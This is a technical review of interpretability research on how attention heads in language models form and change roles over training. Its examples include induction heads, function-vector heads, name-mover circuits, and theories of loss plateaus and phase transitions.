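It is unclear whether finished models still need their syntax heads. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) took four heads in the smallest GPT-2 that usually attend from a verb to its subject. In phrases such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four to attend from "is" to "bed" alone, and checked whether the model preferred "made" to "blooming". The average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72, where 1 means that the model treats the flower as the subject and 0 means that it treats the bed as the subject. This effect was not reliably larger than that of redirecting four random heads, although it was, by a narrow margin, reliably larger on a measure that used the whole distribution over next words.

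Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network carry the same information, or that the heads are left over from an earlier stage of training in which they mattered more. The second idea would reconcile their result with the BERT experiments, but they couldn't test it because GPT-2 has no public intermediate checkpoints. The interventions also differ greatly in scope, since theirs redirected four heads at a single position, while the BERT experiments discouraged every head from attending to any grammatical neighbour for a whole training run. They propose repeating the redirection at successive Pythia checkpoints, which would show whether the heads lose influence over time.

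Some heads still have an influence. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying three heads in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model improved or maintained BLiMP accuracy on sentences like "Which book did she read?", where the opening phrase belongs with a later verb. So the weak effect in GPT-2 can't be taken as typical of syntax heads.

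Suppressing one strategy doesn't always make a model adopt another. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), models have to produce a word form that isn't in the prompt. Early in pretraining, their answers follow the closest example in the prompt, and later they follow the value requested in the prompt. Penalising the heads that favour copying neither caused this change nor enabled the models to produce the missing form. Training them on synthetic documents that define word endings and then include questions about them did both.

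## Language models: induction heads form and later change

Induction heads are the best-documented case of an attention circuit forming while a language model trains on ordinary text. They usually appear within the first few percent of training. Researchers who examined later checkpoints found that many heads lose their first role, sometimes while other heads take it over.

If removing an attention head stops affecting the model's answer as training continues, the model may have adopted a new algorithm, meaning it reaches the answer by different steps, or different heads may be carrying out the same steps. Suppose head A copies a name from earlier in the text. The algorithm stays the same if head B starts copying the name instead, but changes if the model starts recalling the name from its weights. Ablating head A can't distinguish these changes because it no longer affects the answer in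 either case.

### A sudden gain from context

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated string of random tokens, it both attended to the token that induction would copy and raised that token's logit.

The researchers measured how much a model gains from context with an *in-context learning score*, which is its loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right token, measured in nats. Early in training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the gap grew to roughly 0.4 nats, which means that the right token got about 1.5 times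 as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average.

Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came 1–2% of the way through training. The loss curve also had a visible bump there. One-layer models, which can't form the usual two-layer circuit, had neither the bump nor the large gain from context. Before the window, the loss of small multi-layer models followed that of a one-layer model, so their extra layers had apparently contributed little.

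The models' errors also changed as expected from induction. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* from before and after the window. The model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". The first "Mrs Potter" is therefore a separating input from ordinary text, on which the new circuit gives the wrong answer.

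The coincidence in time is only a correlation. The researchers ruled out a scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and a second dataset gave the same result in small models. For the large models, they had about 15 checkpoints, with the step number doubling each time. The whole window covers a single doubling, so they couldn't tell from the checkpoints which change came first.

### Smeared keys and ablations

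Olsson and colleagues next made induction easier and checked whether the gain from context came earlier. The researchers built the information that a previous-token head normally supplies into the keys. Each head mixed the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new kⱼ = σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁

The head learns σ, a number between 0 and 1. In the sequence D A B C A, a head with σ = 0 gives B, at position 3, the key of the A before it. The final A then matches position 3, and the head can copy B without help from an earlier layer. With these *smeared keys*, one-layer models developed the large gain from context, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual.

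This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the timing is. But smeared keys could also help other mechanisms that need the preceding token. The researchers add that the experiment doesn't rule out a later change of mechanism.

The best evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in small models. In the models without MLPs, nearly all the gain from context depended on induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. In the researchers' explanation, a model can predict some tokens either from context or from knowledge stored in its weights, so context adds more when an ablation damages that knowledge. If so, the stored knowledge stayed in use after the induction heads had formed, and the new circuit did not replace it.

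Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows:

| Models | Induction heads contribute to the gain | Induction heads produce most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, without MLPs | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for large models, but it describes heads in them that passed the copying test on random tokens and also did more abstract matching. One attended to the next word of a translation in progress. Another, on lines of text that followed one of four templates, gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same template. These examples make it plausible that induction heads in large models do more than literal copying, but a few selected heads can't show what share of the total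 gain in in-context learning they produce. Larger models might also form other two-step circuits in the same window of training, and these could contribute more to the gain than induction does.

Olsson and colleagues also warned that their case was stronger for the window when induction heads form than for the end of training, because much could change inside a model while its score stayed constant.

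### From stored sequences to induction

A small network makes it easier to see what a model does before it has induction heads. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. Throughout training, they estimated the whole model's local learning coefficient, the measure of complexity introduced earlier. They divided training into stages, placing a boundary wherever the curve of these estimates briefly flattened.

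| Stage | What develops |
|---|---|
| 1 | Frequencies of token pairs |
| 2 | Common longer sequences, for which the model starts to use token positions |
| 3 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | Induction heads, with a jump in the gain from context |
| 5 | No major new structure; training converges |

In the first stage, the small language model stores in its weights which token usually follows which, while the model in the Markov-chain experiments counted pairs in the sequence it was reading. For example, a stored pair predicts "York" after "New", but an induction circuit predicts "Haven" if the text has repeatedly mentioned New Haven. The language model therefore moves from in-weights to in-context learning, whereas the picture-labelling models ended up relying on labels stored in their weights.

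Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries between stages using only the complexity curve, then looked for changes in the heads. Most boundaries matched such changes, which is a good reason to take the stages seriously. Other random seeds gave similar divisions. The match doesn't show that a change in complexity causes a head to form, and the researchers call their evidence for a fundamental connection preliminary.

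The mechanism that forms at each stage also doesn't necessarily replace the one before it. Wang and colleagues' evidence of head reuse, described earlier, comes from this same model, which presumably also kept much of its stored knowledge of common sequences.

### Heads whose output represents the task

Literal copying can't solve every task that a prompt defines by example. After "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", the answer is "small", which isn't in the prompt. Research groups led by Todd and by Hendel found that language models represent such a task as a vector. Adding this *function vector* to the model's internal state can make it perform the task without useful examples in the prompt. A *function-vector head* is an attention head whose output carries part of this representation.

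*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) shows what these heads carry when a model translates words. When the researchers patched the heads' outputs from one translation prompt into another, the language of the answer changed. Patching the outputs of a different set, *concept induction heads*, changed the meaning of the answer instead. For example, if the model was about to give the French word for "dog", the first patch might produce the Italian word for "dog", and the second the French word for "cat". Translation needs both kinds of head, so removing either damages it.

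Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For the induction score, they repeated a string of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention a head gave to the token that induction would copy. For the function-vector score, they did the following for each task:

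1. They averaged the head's output over many correct prompts.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. They replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average, and measured how much the right answer gained.

Suppose shuffling turns the prompt above into "hot → short, tall → cold, big →", and the model then gives "small" a probability of 0.05. If inserting one head's average output raises that probability to 0.30, the head scores 0.25 on this prompt. This score measures the head's causal effect on the model's prediction, whereas the induction score describes only where a head attends.

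Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets shared no heads in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

### Which heads matter for learning from examples

To find out which set the models depended on, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing random heads.

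Some of this damage could have come from heads with high scores on both measures. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads again but kept any in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, accuracy then fell by about as much as it did when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy greatly. The two sets mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

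*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) seems to disagree, since removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered scores on similar tasks more than removing random heads did. However, that comparison didn't exclude heads with both roles from removal, and Yin and Steinhardt got the same result when they didn't exclude them either.

The conflict with Olsson and colleagues has more to do with what each group measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. Both results can therefore hold in the same model, because induction heads help it predict tokens late in a text while function-vector heads help it work out a task from a few examples.

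### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt then computed both scores at eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector scores started to rise around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and kept rising until the end of training. Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to improve as the induction heads formed and continued to do so afterwards.

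Early in training, many heads that later became strong function-vector heads had induction scores as high as those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

The one-way pattern held in every model they checked, but timing may explain part of it. Function-vector scores were low everywhere for the first tenth of training, so a head had little chance to take on that role first. The researchers also followed only heads that ranked highly at the end of training, so their curves leave out any that carried function vectors halfway through and later lost both roles.

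This is a change of algorithm for an individual head, which first finds a token to copy and later represents a task. It is less certain that the model as a whole changed how it solves the tasks. Induction heads might have produced the early gain in accuracy, but the published ablations cover only fully trained models. Repeating them at each checkpoint would show whether the answers that function-vector heads determine late in training were determined by induction heads earlier.

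Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations and favour the view that an induction head is an early version of a function-vector head. On this view, the head learns induction first because it is simpler, and the more effective function-vector mechanism gradually replaces it. This fits the order of events and the small effect of removing the remaining induction heads, but it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

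Alternatively, these heads may combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention serves several purposes, even though they still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt think this less likely, because removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still does a lot of damage. But their test spared only the top 2% of heads by induction score, and a typical function-vector head ranks just below that. Many of the heads they removed may therefore also have had substantial induction scores, which weakens this objection.

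Yin and Steinhardt suggested preventing induction heads from forming to test whether they are a necessary first step toward the later skill. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* comes close to this experiment by masking the loss on tokens that induction could predict. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and didn't go through the usual sudden change, but they still learned tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

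Strong induction heads are therefore probably not necessary for that skill. The weaker heads that remained might have been enough to start it, so the experiment doesn't rule out every version of the first explanation. Induction heads could also speed up the later mechanism in ordinary training without being essential.

### The same steps in different heads

In other cases, one head takes over another's role while the algorithm stays the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examined Pythia models at up to 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. The researchers tested behaviour in models of up to 12 billion parameters and traced circuits in those of up to 2.8 billion. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

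Their most detailed case uses sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The finished models solve this in three steps:

| Step | Heads | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the repetition | Induction heads and, in some models, duplicate-token heads | Register that "John" has already occurred |
| Redirect attention | S-inhibition heads | Steer later heads away from "John" |
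| Choose the name | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | Copy "Mary" and lower the score of "John" |

In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Performance on the task didn't fall, because other heads copied the name instead.

A *successor head* raises the score of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Such heads help the model complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Successor behaviour also shifted between heads towards the end of training, when the model's main successor head lost it just as a head in the last layer acquired more of it.

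To check whether the algorithm for choosing the name had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured each of its steps separately. They used *path patching*, which alters what one group of heads sends to another and leaves the first group's other connections alone. They scored each expected connection by dividing the effect of altering it by the effect of altering everything that could influence the receiving heads. For example, if altering what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers lowers the margin between "Mary" and "John" by 1.5, and altering the input from all earlier heads lowers it by 2, the connection scores 75%.

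The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that choose the name. They stayed stable in all four model sizes, even when individual heads changed roles. This stability is better evidence that the algorithm persists than constant accuracy would be.

Tigges and colleagues worked out the three steps from the end of training and began measuring only once every type of head was present, so their measurements don't show what heuristic, if any, came before the circuit. A score of 50% also means the model may be reaching the answer in other ways. They studied simple tasks in one family of models, and they expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

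Tigges and colleagues suggest that performance may stay stable because of *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate when one part fails, but they didn't test this. Their diagram of the finished circuit lists head 6 in layer 4, the former name mover, among the induction heads. This head may have moved to an earlier step of the same algorithm instead of leaving the circuit, or it may have had both roles all along.

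In a second example, subject-verb agreement, Yao and colleagues found that two heads in layer 15 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model at first carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end of training, while one of the original two kept a weaker influence. The importance scores combine how necessary and how sufficient each head is, so the change is not only in where the heads attend.

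These heads carry the same information, but the rest of the computation may differ. Layer 15 is the last layer of that model, so no later layer can process the output of a head there, whereas two later layers can process the output of a head in layer 13. Two heads with the same function can therefore belong to somewhat different circuits.

### Factual recall in OLMo-7B

A model that recalls facts needs many associations, and its attention heads could specialise in some of them. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi and colleagues studied this possibility in OLMo-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using 160 facts of ten types, such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". They examined 40 checkpoints taken between 20 and 838 billion tokens of training, and the final model, trained on 2.7 trillion tokens.

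For each predicted token, the researchers traced the computation backwards and kept only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then assigned each head the broadest role that it qualified for:

| Role | Where the head contributes | Heads at the first checkpoint | Heads at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Tokens throughout the sentences | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | Subjects and answers | 0 | 13 |
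| Relation-specific | Answers of one type, such as capitals | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-specific | The answer to a single fact | 11 | 99 |

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. More than four fifths of them were general at first, and just over half were at the end. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 100 billion tokens, and on facts about people after about 290 billion. Heads kept changing roles after that.

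General heads were the most stable, with 95% keeping their role from one checkpoint to the next. Only 48% of fact-specific heads kept theirs, while 29% became inactive and 21% became relation-specific.

These figures probably overstate how much the computation changed. The threshold noise described earlier especially affects fact-specific heads, because they need to contribute to only one token of one answer. Noise may not be the only reason for the low overlap between the final model's fact-specific heads and those at the previous checkpoint, since more than two thirds of training took place between the two.

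Hakimi and colleagues didn't ablate the heads, and each head's role describes where it contributes, not what it computes. The results are evidence that different heads take part as training continues, but they can't establish whether the model recalls facts by a new algorithm. The MLPs looked more stable than the heads, but the researchers treated each layer's MLP as a single unit, and a unit that large is likely to contribute to almost everything.

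### Turnover among induction heads

Even the heads that perform induction change during training. Xu tested every head at successive checkpoints of three language models that use about 1 billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. Xu reports ten checkpoints per model, but the paper lists nine for Pythia, nine for OLMo and eight for OLMoE.

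Induction appeared at about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, at about 10 billion in OLMo, and by 20 billion in OLMoE, whose published checkpoints start there. Pythia's preceding checkpoint was at 1 billion tokens, so induction could have formed at any point between the two, which is compatible with the window Olsson and colleagues found.

As the section on detection described, the early and final sets of induction heads overlapped by only about a third. Xu's figures imply the following changes:

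| Model | Early heads | Dropped out | Joined later | Final heads | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.29 |

Pythia and OLMo have the same overlap for different reasons. Most of Pythia's early heads dropped out, while OLMo kept its only early head and added two. The sets are so small that a single head near the threshold changes the overlap considerably. Raising or lowering the threshold moved the overlap between 0.2 and 0.5.

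Two of the heads that dropped out in OLMoE had the highest induction scores of all at the first checkpoint. Each gave the expected position more than 150 times as much attention as other positions, but by the end these ratios had fallen to about 3 and 1.

The sets depend on an attention score, which can miss changes in what a head contributes. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) followed heads that had a known role at the end of training and found mismatches in both directions. At step 1,000, OLMo depended on such heads even though they didn't yet have the expected attention pattern. In Pythia at step 512, the heads had the pattern, but the model didn't yet depend on them.

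Xu therefore removed the heads that had dropped out and found that their effect on induction depended on what they had become. All three in Pythia had turned into *attention sinks*, heads that direct most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Removing them when induction first appeared reduced accuracy on a test with random tokens by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training made no difference.

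One early OLMoE head also became a sink and lost its effect. Another came to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after that occurrence. Removing this head still reduced performance by 3.1 points, although it no longer passed the test for induction heads. Both heads belong to the same model, so its architecture can't explain the difference between them.

Xu interprets the new pattern as another step of the same induction algorithm, the one that finds where the current token occurred before. Another OLMoE head, which attended to previous occurrences throughout training but never to the token after them, supports this interpretation. Removing it reduced performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer.

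The standard two-head circuit needs no such step, because its previous-token head has already marked the right position. Olsson and colleagues describe a variant in GPT-2 that does need it, in which one head finds the current token's previous occurrence and copies its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Xu's ablations show that the heads in OLMoE contribute to induction, but not whether they work this way.

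Xu concludes that the ability to perform induction is stable while the heads that implement it change. Xu's evidence for stability is weaker than that of Tigges and colleagues, who measured the steps of the algorithm directly. Accuracy on Xu's test was only 4–5% at the end of training, but in Pythia it must have been above 10% when induction first appeared, since removing three heads lowered it by that much. The models may have come to rely less on copying when given random tokens, even if the circuit works as before. Xu also studied only one training run of each model, and different heads could take on these roles in another run.

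## Why simple rules come first, and when a new circuit follows

Part of the explanation for plateaus and sudden changes needs no transformer at all. Take a circuit with two parts, a and b, that works only if both parts do, so that its output is their product. If the right output is 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Training changes each number in the direction that lowers the loss. With very small steps, a limit called *gradient flow*, the rates of change are

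da/dt = b(1 − ab)  db/dt = a(1 − ab)

The learning signal for each part, a or b, is proportional to the value of the other. If both start at 0.01, each gets about a hundredth of the signal it would get if the other were finished. The loss stays above 81% of its starting value for about 3.5 units of time, then falls to 1% in about 2.2 more. If both start at 0.001, the loss stays above 81% for about 5.8 units, then falls equally fast. This is only an illustration, and its time units don't correspond to training steps.

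At a = b = 0, neither part gets any signal, although raising both together would lower the loss. This is called a *saddle point*, and the plateau is the time training takes to move away from it.

A third part makes the wait much longer. With the loss ½(1 − abc)² and all three parts starting at 0.01, the wait is about 98 units of time, and the loss then falls in about 2. Setting c to 1 from the start brings the wait back to 3.5. If b and c are both set to 1, the loss starts falling immediately. Fixing different parts in turn can therefore show which ones depend on each other to learn.

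### Which parts of an induction circuit cause the delay

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The model saw two labelled pictures and had to label a third, with the labels drawn anew for each input from a set of five. From the first training step, they held some of the model's internal values at what a finished circuit would produce and let the rest of the model learn, a method they call *clamping*.

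Accuracy first levelled off at 50%, because the model had learned to pick one of the two labels in the context but not how to tell which was right. It then rose to 99.99%. Early in training, the first layer's direct route to the output helped lower the loss, perhaps through a simple skip-trigram rule. By the end, cutting this route reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so at least this part of the early solution no longer mattered.

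The clamping experiments used a single second-layer head:

| Fixed from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| Entire first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying of the label | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
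| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth fall |
| First layer and matching | Smooth fall |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts depend on each other to develop during training: the first layer, the second layer's matching of the query picture to the context, and its copying of the label. Earlier explanations had mostly treated copying as easy. The researchers also found that adding more classes of picture slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the drop in the loss, so the loss curve alone wouldn't have shown which part was slowed.

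The researchers also kept the clamped first layer's output separate from everything else in the residual stream, which made it better than a real first layer and may explain part of the speed-up. Extra heads also sped up learning, since each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together.

### Why a partial solution forms a plateau

The two-part example starts with a circuit that does nothing, whereas a transformer on a plateau often follows a working heuristic. Varre and colleagues (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training slows down there. An n-gram rule predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, so the unigram, bigram and trigram rules are the cases n = 1, 2 and 3. If the best rule is an n-gram rule, the researchers prove that the learning signal almost vanishes at weights that implement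 a k-gram rule for any smaller k. Up to constant factors, its size is at most

√c × (squared error of the k-gram estimate) + T√c e⁻ᶜ

Here T is the sequence length and c sets the size of the attention weights. The error in the first term is the gap between the frequencies the model counts in the context and the true probabilities given the same k − 1 tokens. This gap shrinks as the context gets longer. The second term shrinks as c grows, by a factor of about 105 when c goes from 5 to 10.

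Intuitively, a model at such a point already makes the best use of the tokens it attends to, so small adjustments to how it uses them don't help. To improve, it would have to attend to a token further back. But its attention to that token is close to zero, and so is the learning signal for increasing it.

The proof applies to a simplified "disentangled" transformer, which keeps the outputs of its heads in separate slots instead of adding them together. The signal vanishes only as both T and c go to infinity. The theorem also doesn't establish that training reaches these points, or how long it stays near them. The evidence that it reaches them comes from experiments such as Edelman and colleagues', in which the model followed each simpler rule in turn.

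### How long the plateau lasts

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, calculated the length of a plateau for a small transformer that learns two rules. For each input, the model has to output both the token two places before the last, which is a very simple 4-gram rule, and the answer an induction head would give. A constant α sets the importance of the 4-gram rule relative to the induction rule.

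The researchers prove that the loss on the 4-gram rule falls to 1% of its starting value while the loss on the induction rule is still at 99% or more. The induction rule then stays on a plateau for a time proportional to

(1 + α)² L log(1/σ) / w²

where L is the sequence length, σ is the starting size of the weights, and w is the strength of the matching that the model has to learn. Doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau, and raising α from 1 to 3 quadruples it. Gibson and colleagues' theory, for a different reduced model, gives a somewhat weaker effect of length.

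The induction head develops later for two reasons. First, it matches tokens with the product of a query weight and a key weight, and both start close to zero. The head for the 4-gram rule chooses positions with a single weight, which gets a strong signal from the start. The product leads to the log(1/σ) in the delay, as in the two-part example, where each tenfold reduction of the starting weights adds 2.3 units to the wait. Second, the induction rule accounts for only a small share of the initial loss, and this share shrinks as sequences get longer.

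The model has only six trainable parameters. Its inputs are drawn from a normal distribution instead of being tokens, and the loss is the squared error. Wang and colleagues also assume small starting weights and long sequences, and they train the first layer completely before the second. The two second-layer heads then learn independently, because each produces its own output. The 4-gram rule therefore can't delay the induction head, and the finished model needs both. The theorem explains why the model learns one rule before the other, but neither rule takes over from the other.

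*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a fuller transformer. An MLP first learns which earlier tokens matter, then each first-layer head focuses on one of these tokens, and finally the second layer's matching grows stronger. According to Wang and colleagues, the layers in this proof are also trained one after another, so the order may partly reflect the training method.

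*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* avoids this limitation by letting all the weights change together. It proves that for a broad class of tasks, a model that starts with weights built from a few basic operations, such as "read the previous position", keeps that form throughout training. A few coordinates can then describe the competition between circuits. When several in-context circuits could solve a task, the starting weights determined which one the model learned, and sharp boundaries separated the starting weights that led to each circuit. The proof doesn't show that a model that starts with ordinary random weights moves into this simple form, although the experiments suggest that it does.

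### Heads that begin with the same pattern

In Wang and colleagues' model, each head's role is fixed from the start, but real heads take on different roles during training. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studied this in a model with one attention layer and three heads. The next token depended on the previous 12, split into three groups of four, and the groups differed in how strongly they affected it. These effects were the same in every sequence, so the model could store them in its weights.

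By step 60, all three heads were attending mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The model's predictions first came close to those of a model limited to four earlier tokens, then to those of one limited to eight, and finally matched those of a model that used all 12.

The three heads start out almost identical, so they get almost the same learning signal and all adopt the strongest pattern, each supplying about a third of its effect. Small initial differences between them grow until one head moves away from this pattern and the other two supply half each. In the theory, the departing head begins to process tokens in the way that suits the second group while it is still attending to the first. This adds an error to the output, which the remaining heads learn to cancel. Signs of the same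 cancellation also appear in a simplified version of the transformer.

When the heads started exactly identical, they stayed identical, and the model learned only the first pattern. When all three groups were equally important, the model learned one pattern and then the other two together. Smaller training sets also reduced the number of stages. With 600 samples, the model relied mainly on the two most important groups and gave the third very little weight. A model may keep a partial solution because it has too little data to learn the rest.

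To make the proofs possible, Yüksel and colleagues replace token prediction with a regression task. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated, that each group has a single position, and that the groups have unrelated effects of different sizes. In their model, heads attend to positions regardless of the tokens there. The proof that one head learns the second pattern also assumes that the other heads adjust much faster than this head and that it doesn't return to the first pattern.

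### Simple patterns or common ones?

The model in this experiment first learned the pattern with the largest effect on its predictions. That pattern was no simpler than the others, since each group had four positions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, raises a similar doubt about simplicity bias in general. Models may instead favour common patterns, which also tend to be simple in natural data. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need data in which a complicated pattern is common and a simple one is rare.

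Whether an attention model learns in stages also depends on how it is trained. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a model that learns one head at a time. Each head learns the most prominent remaining feature, and the loss plateaus before each drop. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) discusses the same behaviour in models with *linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax. These models did not learn one head at a time when trained with a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that makes updates about equally large in all directions of a weight matrix.

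### Softmax makes the change abrupt

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared softmax with linear attention in a model with one attention layer and one head. The model had to output the preceding token at every position, which is the task of a previous-token head. The researchers varied the number of training sequences and examined which attention pattern each model learned. Their results therefore show the effect of the amount of data, not when a circuit forms during a training run.

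| Training sequences | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Even over all positions | Contributes nothing |
| 100 | Still even | Even over all positions |
| About 300 | Jumps to the previous token | Starts to favour the previous token |
| 800 | Previous token | Mostly the previous token |

Uniform attention gives token frequencies, so the softmax model jumps directly from a counting rule to copying. Physicists call such a jump a *first-order phase transition*. Both attention patterns are locally stable, and the model switches when the distant one becomes better than the current one. Linear attention begins with a *second-order transition*, in which uniform attention grows continuously from zero, and then shifts gradually to copying.

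If a softmax head gives 25 positions equal scores, each gets 4% of its attention. Raising the right position's score by 1 increases its share only to 10%, and reaching 50% takes a rise of about 3.2. Regularisation penalises higher scores, so a small rise adds more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, although a large rise can be a net improvement. With linear attention, by contrast, each increase of 1 in the score adds the same amount of attention.

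Lavie and colleagues' theory calculates the most probable attention pattern from the training data and a preference for small weights, and it predicted the transitions well. For linear attention, the comparison included only training runs that reached the best solution, but all the softmax runs reached it. The amount of data needed for the transition grows with the sequence length L, roughly as L(ln L)² with softmax and as L¹·⁵ with linear attention, so softmax should need less data once sequences are long enough. Softmax also makes the transition more sudden.

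Lavie and colleagues conclude that copying in softmax models appears without warning. That is too strong if it means nobody could see the circuit forming during a single run. In the modular-addition network, the circuit grew for thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped. Their theory also covers only the copying step in a single layer, with random tokens, very wide models and strong regularisation. They don't know whether adding the second layer of an induction circuit would change the type of transition.

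### Do partial solutions speed up the next one?

Theories of learning in stages disagree on whether an early solution helps the later one. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, give the best-known argument that it does. Suppose a network receives 100 inputs, each either 1 or −1, and has to learn the product x₁x₂x₃. On random inputs, the product is uncorrelated with any single input or pair, so the network gets no useful signal until it combines the right three inputs, out of 161,700 possible groups of three.

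Now suppose the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The network can find x₁ first because it correlates with the target by itself. Multiplying x₁ by each of the other inputs then reveals x₁x₂, and repeating this with x₁x₂ reveals x₁x₂x₃. A step-by-step search checks only 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 candidates.

Abbe and colleagues prove that a certain type of network can learn such *staircase functions* efficiently by combining simple features into more complex ones layer by layer. The proof uses a special training method that updates the layers in turn, but experiments with standard image networks and ordinary training also succeeded. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later measure, *leap complexity*, which is the size of the largest step in the staircase. The function above has a leap of 1 because each term adds one new input. The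 function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 3, so learning its first term helps much less with learning the second.

Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, found a similar effect with attention heads. The task extends induction to several lookups. If the input contains the pairs A B, B C and C D, the model has to start from A and find D. Muşat trained 64 models, with one to eight layers, to output only the last symbol of a three-step chain, and all of them failed. When the models also had to output the intermediate symbols, they could learn the task, although symbols later in the chain required more layers.

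Muşat then followed a 24-layer model with one head per layer as it learned four-step chains with these intermediate answers. After about 450 epochs of slow progress, an induction circuit formed in layers 14 and 21 and found the second symbol. Soon after, a head in layer 22 used that circuit's output to find the third symbol. Heads in layers 23 and 24 later extended the chain to the fourth and fifth symbols. This is a particularly clear case of reuse, because each new head depends on the ones that formed before it.

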